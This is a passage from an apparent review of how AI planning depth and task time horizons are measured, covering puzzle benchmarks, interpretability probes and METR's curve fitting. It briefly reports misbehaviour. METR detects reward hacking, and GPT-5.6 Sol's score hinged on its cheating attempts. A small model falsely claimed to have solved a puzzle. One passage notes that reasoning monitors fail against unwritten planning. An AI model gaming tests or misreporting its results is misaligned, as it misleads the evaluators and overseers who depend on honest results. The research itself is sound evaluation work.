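Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning of three models and had them choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of cases. Restoring only the paragraphs that mentioned no later moves lowered this to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and restoring deeper paragraphs made almost no further difference. The researchers conclude that deep lookahead has a negligible effect on the decision.

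This experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. A paragraph that mentions only the first move may contain a verdict, such as that the move looks strong, which the model reached by looking further ahead. Restoring that paragraph restores the result of the deeper search without the search itself. To test whether deep search affects the verdict, the researchers would have to remove that search before the model writes the verdict.

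### Why the length of a solution is not planning depth

Puzzles avoid the need to model a player. In Blocksworld, the block-stacking environment that Everitt and colleagues also used, the system gets a starting arrangement and a target, and writes a list of actions to get from one to the other. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) uses 9,132 generated problems of this kind, with 3 to 12 blocks. A conventional planning program solved each one in 3 to 39 actions, and another program checked the answers action by action. PlanBench, a widely used collection of planning tests for language models, also includes Blocksworld problems of this type.

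It is a mistake to treat the number of actions at which a system's success drops as its planning depth, as Tower of Hanoi shows. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so ten discs need 1,023.

If a system makes a mistake on a fraction $e$ of its moves and never corrects one, its chance of solving the puzzle is

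$$P = (1-e)^{2^n - 1}$$

| Discs | Moves needed | Success with 1% mistakes | Success with 0.1% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Solving Tower of Hanoi requires no looking ahead. A player can move the smallest disc on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and make the only legal move with another disc on the turns in between. A system that follows this rule and occasionally makes a mistake could produce the results in either column, even though the 1% column looks like the results of a system that can plan only about 100 moves ahead.

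The number of correct moves before the first mistake also depends on the error rate per move. A system that errs on 1% of its moves will average about 100 correct ones on a long puzzle, whatever its planning depth. *BeyondBench* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small model, made 22 correct moves on a seven-disc Tower of Hanoi and then illegally put disc 5 on top of disc 3. It wrote about 40 more moves and claimed success at move 63, although the puzzle needs 127. A six-disc puzzle needs 63, so the model may have remembered something about the solution without keeping track of the discs.

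The length of the plan a system writes is a poor measure of its planning depth. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) reports that a conventional planner needed 39.56 actions on average, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote plans averaging 16.69 actions, of which 11.34 were valid. Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning wrote plans of about the right length but solved only 63% of the problems.

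### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, started a public argument in June 2025 about what such puzzles measure. It tested models that reason in writing, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that could be made steadily larger. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, which was around seven or eight discs for Tower of Hanoi. The models also wrote less reasoning once the puzzles became too hard, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving ability for planning tasks.

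*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, made three main objections. First, the solutions were very long, and some models stopped on purpose, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Second, some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, actors and their human agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. Six or more pairs can't all cross if the boat holds only three people. Third, the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each Hanoi move is trivial to find, while a Blocksworld player has many options at every step.

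Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. Nearly all the answers were correct, though there were only a few trials. This shows that the models can reproduce the method, but many textbooks contain it, so the test doesn't measure planning either.

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in response. They restricted River Crossing to five pairs or fewer and pointed out that the models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. They dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. For the remaining puzzles, they showed that the models made mistakes long before running out of space. With ten discs, the first illegal move typically came within the first 100 or so of 1,023, which a decision to stop early can't explain.

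Random slips don't fully explain the results either. Switching off the randomness in DeepSeek-R1's choice of words didn't improve its performance. That doesn't rule out slips, since a model can make the same mistake every time even without randomness. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after move 100 with ten discs and before move 50 with 12. If it had slipped at a constant rate, the first mistake would have come at about the same point in both, because both solutions are much longer than the average run of correct moves.

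Giving the models a solution method in the prompt made no difference, which Shojaee and colleagues treat as evidence that the models can't follow a procedure reliably. This is a reasonable conclusion for Tower of Hanoi. For Checker Jumping, in which red and blue pieces swap sides, the method was to try every possible move and backtrack from dead ends. Following that method by hand still requires a long search, so it is less surprising that providing it didn't help.

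Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. However, short requests don't stop mistakes from adding up, because one wrong move anywhere still ruins the attempt.

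On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same model succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which takes up to 200 moves, but struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The large puzzle has a simple solution in which one pair stays with the boat and ferries the others across, one pair per trip. The small puzzles have few valid routes, so a player has to search for one. Success therefore depended much more on how hard each move was to find than on the number of moves.

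### Current results and disguised puzzles

The models in that dispute date from 2025, and newer ones do very well on standard planning tests. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of problems across four PlanBench tasks without help. GPT-5.4 solved far fewer on its own, but a method built on PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, raised its score to 100% on three of the tasks and over 90% on the fourth.

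Longer and more complicated problems still cause failures, at least for older models. In *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent built on o3 attempted 50 Blocksworld problems that needed roughly 4 to 80 steps. The problems fell into five categories of ten, and the agent solved between 60% and 100% of each category. Some categories added complications such as block sizes or hidden information, so the results don't isolate the effect of length. The agent tried each problem only once, so a difference of two or three successes between categories could easily be due to chance.

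A high score may also come from memory. Blocksworld is decades old, and its problems and solutions are widely available online. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models do badly on River Crossing because they have seen few large examples of it. PlanBench tests for memorisation with Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words. A system that plans should also solve the disguised version, since its shortest solution has the same steps under different names.

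A lower score on the disguised version can mean that the new names confused the system rather than that it can't plan. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), QwQ-32B, an open model that reasons in writing, did very well on both versions, but its successful solutions to the disguised one typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens, far more than for the ordinary one. The planning problem was the same, so the extra text probably went into working out what the words meant. High scores on disguised tasks are also ambiguous. Gemini 3 Flash nearly mastered four PlanBench tasks, two of them disguised, but the disguised versions are now public too, and a model may have learned to recognise them.

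### Positions where the tempting move loses

A more direct test uses positions where the move that looks best depends on how far ahead the player looks. In the four-in-a-row example above, a player who looks one move ahead chooses the move worth 2.3. A player who also considers white's reply sees that this move is worth 0.3 and chooses the other. The evaluator calculates which move a search of each depth would choose, and keeps the positions where every search shallower than some depth $d$ picks a losing move and every search of depth $d$ or more picks the right one. The evaluator then plots the system's success rate against $d$ and looks for the depth at which it falls to the rate of a player who can't see the trap.

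The preferred move has to change only once as players look further ahead. If white's reply makes black's first move look bad, but black's next move would make it look good again, then players who look one and three moves ahead will choose the same move, and the position can't distinguish them.

Van Opheusden and colleagues looked in real games for positions where their model made very different predictions with and without search. In one, the version without search predicted a losing move, while the full model predicted a move that leads to a draw, but only through a forced sequence of ten moves.

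*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* uses people's choices in gem-collecting puzzles to infer how far ahead they plan. The researchers grouped the puzzles by the minimum depth needed to solve them, from one to eight. They then compared each person's choices, up to the first time the person backtracked, with those of artificial planners of each depth. In all eight groups, the planner with exactly the minimum required depth matched people's choices best.

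People don't seem to have one fixed planning depth. They seem to look as far ahead as a problem requires, at least up to eight steps, so a test made of easy problems would underestimate them. Similarly, an AI model that looks two moves ahead at four-in-a-row may be unable to look further, or may stop there because two moves usually seem enough. To find its limit, an evaluator needs problems that require looking further and further ahead.

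Tests that use trap positions can also overestimate planning depth, because a system may avoid a trap through knowledge alone. AlphaGo's policy network, which doesn't search, could avoid many traps with a planning depth of zero, and an expert can do the same with a trap they have seen before. Evaluators can reduce this problem by using unfamiliar games and by including positions that look like traps but where the tempting move is right. Those positions would help identify systems that avoid obvious moves by default.

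To extend the idea to the coding agent, an evaluator could write several versions of the web shop in which the obvious fix to the tax function passes the tests but breaks something else. The function that breaks would call the tax function directly in one version and through two or three other functions in the others. In the control versions, the obvious fix would be right. An agent that can run the whole program after each edit might discover the damage without predicting it, so the evaluator would have to score its first edit.

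### Whether estimates agree across games

Estimates of planning depth based on puzzle length do not agree across puzzles, as they should if planning depth is a general property of a system. Shojaee and colleagues found that accuracy fell as solutions got longer within each type of puzzle, but not across types. The same models solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves, but consistently failed at River Crossing and Checker Jumping puzzles that needed about 10. The researchers therefore use length to compare results only within one type of puzzle.

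Estimates of people's planning depth also vary with experience. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026), Collins, Zhang and colleagues compare people new to a game with an expert model, based on the four-in-a-row work, that searches about five moves deep. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of that research, newcomers rely on quick, shallow simulation. A person might therefore search five moves deep in a familiar game and much less deeply in one they learned that morning.

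Chen and colleagues studied only one game and say that their findings may not hold elsewhere. A stronger test, following Campbell and Fiske, would estimate planning depth for the same AI models in several games, using both fitted search models and trap positions. If the two methods gave similar rankings of the AI models within each game but the rankings changed between games, planning depth would be real but specific to the game.

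## Planning read from a network's internal activity

Moves alone often can't show whether a player looked ahead or recognised the position. With a neural network, researchers can also search its activations for information about future moves or words, and test whether the network uses that information.

### What a probe shows

Researchers can train a probe, the kind of small classifier used in the grid-world study, to predict a future move or word from a network's activations. Most probes are linear:

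$$\Pr(\text{future word}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer and one position in the text, $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned from examples, and the softmax function turns the scores for all possible words into probabilities. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had language models finish 1,000 rhyming couplets, stored the activations, and trained probes of this kind to predict the last word of the second line. They tested the probes on 200 other couplets.

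Even if a probe can predict the last word of the second line from activations at the line break, the model may not have chosen that word yet, because the probe may have worked it out itself. To check this, researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights, or on the raw input, and see how much worse it does.

A model's future output may also be easy to predict even when the model isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, but writing the next even number takes no planning. Ma and Rui therefore also probed ordinary text. Their probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. The probes did far better on the last word of a couplet, which is also about eight tokens after the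 line break.

Even then, the network may not use the information. The usual test is activation patching, which the grid-world study also used:

1. Run the network on an input and record its output.
2. Run it on a slightly altered input that calls for a different answer, and store the activations.
3. Run it on the original input again, but replace the activations at one layer and position with the stored ones.
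4. Compare the outputs. If the answer changes, the network was using information from that place.

A related method, steering, pushes the activations towards a chosen concept without a second input. Either kind of edit can break the network instead of redirecting it, so researchers also need to show that similar edits elsewhere have little effect.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network alone chooses a move after processing the board once, and it still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

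They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move. They discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since these probably don't require looking ahead, and those that Leela got wrong. This left 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations for the square h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

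For patching, Jenner and colleagues altered each position by one piece or square, and kept the alterations that changed Leela's preference a lot but hardly affected the weaker network. In layer 10, replacing the activations on the square where the third move lands with those from the altered position lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, replacing the activations on the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

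They also found a route by which this information travels. Attention heads move information between squares, and in one head a single number controls how much the first move's square receives from the third move's square. The network computes about 1.5 million such numbers for each position, but setting this one to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles.

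Finally, a probe predicted the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a randomly initialised copy of Leela. The probe's accuracy therefore depended largely on what Leela had learned in training. The probe could still be working out the third move from the trained network's general knowledge of the board, but the patching results make that less likely.

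These results show that Leela looks ahead in some positions, but not how often or how far. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, and tested a single line of play rather than whether Leela compares several. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects are weaker in the rest. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), decoded the opponent's moves with probes, but patching gave no conclusive evidence that the network uses this information.

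### Plans in Sokoban players

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. Some pushes can't be undone, so a careless early move can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, to play the game by trial and error. They gave it no search procedure or explicit model of the game. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that the network's success rate rises by 4.7% if it gets six extra steps to compute before its first move. This suggests planning, but other mechanisms could also benefit from more computation.

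Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore examined the internal activity of a network of the same type. They counted an agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. For each square of the board, they trained a probe to predict which way a box would next leave that square, if at all. The probe's only input was the 32 activations for that square in one layer, and it performed far better than a probe given the board itself.

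When these predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. In one level, the arrows first showed an obvious route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked. This is some evidence that the network evaluates its plans. Bush and colleagues also report that changing the plan inside the network changes the agent's actions.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on much harder levels. They made the smallest change to the activations $h$ that would raise a probe's score for the chosen direction to a level $\alpha$:

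$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

where $p$ is the probe's list of weights. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. The table compares how well each probe predicts the future with how often such an edit changed the agent's behaviour as intended. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed and false predictions.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Successful edits, average | Successful edits, best case |
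|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Three of these probes predict the agent's future behavior moderately well, but edits based on them barely change it, so prediction alone is weak evidence of a plan. The box probe predicts behavior and can also be used to change it. Its edits succeed only 49.3% of the time on average, partly because the agent often ignores an edit that would leave a box stuck. The best-case figure therefore counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works.

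The box probe also predicted moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Those 50 steps belong to one stored route, so they aren't comparable with van Opheusden and colleagues' estimates for people, which count moves in a search that compares alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network generates several plans, evaluates each one and picks the best, though they have low confidence in that conclusion.

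A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), partly explains how the network builds the route. Particular groups of activations store the direction of each future push, and the connections between them extend the route forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Negative values mark obstacles.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

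Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line. Language models write one token at a time, so a model could instead look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. The researchers trained a second network to approximate the model's calculations using "features", units that often respond to a single recognisable concept.

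In the main example, the first line is about someone who sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and the model's second line ends in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit". In another test, they suppressed the features for both words and strengthened one for "green", which affected the final word only when they made the edit at the line break.

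Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. This shows that a word placed at the line break can shape the whole line. It is less clear whether the model usually puts a word there itself, because they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. They also say that the examples they present are successes, and that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

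Hanna and Ameisen use the example to define planning more strictly. A model plans forward if an internal representation of a future word causes it to write that word. It plans backward if the same representation also makes it write a context that leads up to the word. They studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

One test has a model continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an" only if the word after it will be "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it, while the smallest models always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the planned noun made the larger models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening those features improved the choice, even in mid-sized models that usually got it wrong.

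When writing couplets, the Qwen models planned forward but showed little backward planning. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in about 40% of cases for the larger models, which rhymed about 60% of the time without steering. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme made it no easier to reach than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely plans several tokens ahead.

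Ma and Rui compared three families of open models, with up to 70 billion parameters. Their probes detected rhyme information at the line break, most clearly in the largest models. But patching at the line break redirected the rhyme in only one of them, Gemma-3-27B, where it worked 63% of the time at the best layer. With only five pairs of prompts, the uncertainty range is 48% to 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching at the line break had almost no effect, but patching at the last word of the first line worked well.

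These two models apparently attend back to the rhyme word when a rhyme is due. This is enough to write a good couplet, so good rhymes are not evidence of planning. The rhyme information at their line breaks may exist only because that position attends strongly to the word before it.

### Preparing for later words

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, ask why, in general text, activations at one word often help to predict later words. The model may compute something now because it will be useful later, which they call pre-caching, or the features it needs for the next word may happen to be useful later too, which they call breadcrumbs.

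Pre-caching is possible because of how training works. Although a model predicts one word at a time, training adjusts its weights to reduce the errors at all positions together:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the error at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ is the weights as the model uses them at position $i$. The terms with $j > i$ reward the model for computing something at position $i$ that reduces a later error. Wu and colleagues trained without those terms, which they call myopic training. The resulting increase in error, the myopia gap, measures how much the model gains from preparing for later positions.

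They first built a task where preparation should matter. The model reads a sequence of numbers and sometimes has to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten. Computing each sine as its number arrives is much easier than computing all ten at the end. The ordinary models made errors of 0.003 to 0.096, and the myopic ones 0.97 to 1.26. Always answering zero would have given an error of 1.26.

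The result was different on ordinary text. GPT-2, a small model, reached an error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that couldn't use any earlier words reached 5.33. Myopic training lost only about 6% of the benefit of reading the earlier text, so breadcrumbs account for most of that benefit. The gap between normal and myopic training grew in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, which fits the later findings on rhyme. Wu and colleagues trained on passages of only 64 tokens, so they could not have detected preparation over longer distances.

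*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by another method. In Gemma 2, the features that seemed most specialized for later words contributed less to predicting words several tokens ahead than the features the model needed to predict its next word. A probe that recovers future words from a model's activity on ordinary text may therefore be detecting mainly features the model computed for its next word.

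### Steps in a single pass

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) gives the clearest recent figures for how far a language model plans without writing anything down. It tests models on graphs in which several branches of equal length lead out from one starting point. The model is given the list of connections and a target at the end of one branch, and has to name the first node on the way there. All the branches look alike near the start, so it has to trace the whole path. It has to do this with written reasoning switched off, in one forward pass (a single run through its layers).

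| Model and conditions | Planning steps |
|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Best models trained on five steps, tested on longer paths | 8 |
| Models trained to write out their reasoning | 20 (the most tested) |

A model gets credit for a depth if it does better than chance, by a strict statistical test, for at least one number of branches. GPT-5.4 got credit for seven steps, but that doesn't mean it reliably solves seven-step problems. Xu and colleagues treat seven as a lower bound because they couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4. OpenAI has released newer models since.

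Models trained only on six-, seven- or eight-step problems never did better than guessing, but the best models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step ones. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers, trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems, planned at least 15 steps in one pass. Models seem to be limited mostly by whether they discover the method from right and wrong answers alone, and less by whether they can carry it out.

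The horizon also varies with the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's computation before its first output reveals about later tokens. For text generated from a formal grammar, the computation mostly carried information about the next few tokens, while for path-finding it also carried a good deal about tokens further ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) suggests that models are unlikely to work out a whole line of reasoning internally before they start writing it, though on simple tasks their early activations may capture a rough gist.

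### When internal and behavioural depth disagree

Written reasoning is the most common reason for a disagreement. Each token a model writes gives it another pass through its layers, and it can read its earlier steps instead of holding them all internally. A model that can do seven steps in one pass can therefore solve a twenty-step problem by writing out its reasoning. In the 2026 grid-world study, a decoder predicted the model's next move much better from activations recorded after the model had reasoned in writing than from those recorded before.

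The relevant depth depends on the purpose. To predict whether the coding agent will account for the invoicing module, a developer should let it write as much as it normally does. Xu and colleagues care about the single pass because some safety monitoring relies on reading a model's written reasoning, and such monitoring fails if the model can plan at length without writing.

A model's text can also understate its planning, as may have happened in Chen and colleagues' four-in-a-row study. Researchers could test this with probes and patching, since the models in that study are open. Outside researchers can't normally see the activations of closed models such as GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues had to infer its internal planning depth from its answers.

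A network can look ahead and then choose its move without using the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles that a chess network "forgets" and attributes the failures to learned priors that override its look-ahead. A behavioural test would find no planning in those positions.

Behaviour can hide planning even when an agent succeeds. The Sokoban network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which looks like wasted movement. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its decoded plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. The network seems to use the circles to compute for longer before a push it can't undo.

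## How the task-completion time horizon is computed

METR computes an agent's time horizon based only on whether the agent finishes each task and how long the same task takes a person, so the measurement doesn't require looking inside the network. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in skilled human working time, at which a fitted curve puts the agent's chance of success at 50%.

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of results and methods, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. Researchers dispute what the time people take on a task tells us about an agent.

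### Tasks and human times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest are 66 single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples. The remaining seven are machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench, each with a fixed rating of eight hours.

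A task has to be one connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand separate one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. A multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

METR measures how long a task takes by paying people to do it. These contractors work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. For 21 HCAST tasks without usable human times, researchers estimated the length.

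Suppose METR gave the sales tax bug to three contractors. One fixes it in an hour, another takes four hours, and the third gives up after six. The geometric mean of one and four is two, so the bug counts as a two-hour task. The third attempt doesn't affect the result, although it suggests that the bug is harder than a two-hour task. If the third contractor would have needed at least six hours to finish, the geometric mean of all three times would be at least about 2.9 hours.

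Such failures are common. Excluding the very short tasks, only 286 of the 558 human attempts succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%.

The times from successful attempts are noisy too. In a March 2026 note on its method, METR compared tasks that several people had completed and estimated that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. For researchers' estimates, the factor is about four. A task estimated at eight hours could therefore easily have a true length of three hours or twenty.

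### Running and scoring the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small set of development tasks to choose a scaffold, which may be a simple loop or a product such as Claude Code or Codex, and to fix problems that would make the model fail for irrelevant reasons. It then runs the agent on a separate, larger set of tasks, with a limit on time and tokens. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on every task, and METR's method page now lists six runs per task.

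METR counts every run as a success or a failure, so tasks scored on a continuous scale need a pass mark. For HCAST tasks, the pass mark is the target score that the human contractors also had to reach. For RE-Bench tasks, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

METR also looks for reward hacks, in which an agent earns its score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the scores. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat.

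### Fitting the curve

METR now has a length for each task and a success rate for each agent on it. For each agent, it fits a curve that gives the probability of success on a task of length $t$:

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The two unknowns are $h$, the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the predicted probability of success is one half. This is the psychometric ability model with $\log h$ as the ability and $\log t$ as the difficulty. Psychologists usually estimate difficulty from the test-takers' results, but METR sets it in advance from how long the tasks take humans.

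The best-fitting $h$ and $\beta$ are the ones that maximise

$$\sum_i w_i \big[ S_i \log p(t_i) + (1 - S_i) \log (1 - p(t_i)) \big], \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

where $S_i$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded on task $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of tasks in the same family. Tasks in a family resemble one another, so without the weights a large family would have too much influence. With them, a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

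This method assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI systems, which is true on average. In the data from Kwa and colleagues, the logarithm of human completion time accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in success rates averaged over all the models.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. They found that difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

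### A worked example

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, and we can get the horizon for any success rate $p$ by solving the equation of the curve for $t$:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For $p = 0.8$, the bracket equals $\tfrac{1}{4}$.

When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures determine the slope:

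$$\frac{27}{289} = \left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta = \frac{\log 4}{\log(289/27)} \approx \frac{1.386}{2.371} \approx 0.58$$

We can then calculate the rest of the curve.

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

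The curve is quite flat. For the models Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a $\beta$ between about 0.8 and 1. For Opus 4.5, it was almost eleven times shorter. The Decoder concluded that the model outperformed older ones mainly on longer tasks.

A few failures on easy tasks can also flatten the fitted curve. A steep curve makes failure on a one-minute task almost impossible, so even one such failure makes a steep curve fit the data much worse, and the best fit is flatter. METR demonstrated this with the later Claude Opus 4.6 by changing its results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

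Where the curve gives an agent a 50% chance of success, its chance on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. The formula would give about seven seconds for Opus 4.5, but METR says an accurate figure would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which reliable human times are hard to get.

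### Confidence intervals

To estimate how much the result depends on the particular tasks and runs, METR uses a bootstrap, which builds new datasets by resampling the original. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task in the same way, and fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

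The interval around Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon of 289 minutes ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes (about 2 to 21 hours). The upper end is much farther from the estimate because METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to set an upper limit on its ability, and the first suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the problem grew with Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and had an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

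The bootstrap treats the human times as exact. When ErnestScribbler included uncertainty in these times, the intervals widened by a modest 14%, but this accounts only for random errors. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

Random noise in the task length labels can also bias the strongest models' horizons upwards. The most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels. METR estimated the effect in two ways. Capping all lengths at eight hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. The other method adds more noise to the lengths, tracks how the horizons change, and extrapolates back to zero noise. It gives an estimated reduction of about 30% for the strongest models, though METR can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

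This correction and ErnestScribbler's correction for failed attempts work in opposite directions and are of similar size. They might partly cancel out, but nobody can tell without better data on how long humans take to complete the long tasks.

### The doubling time

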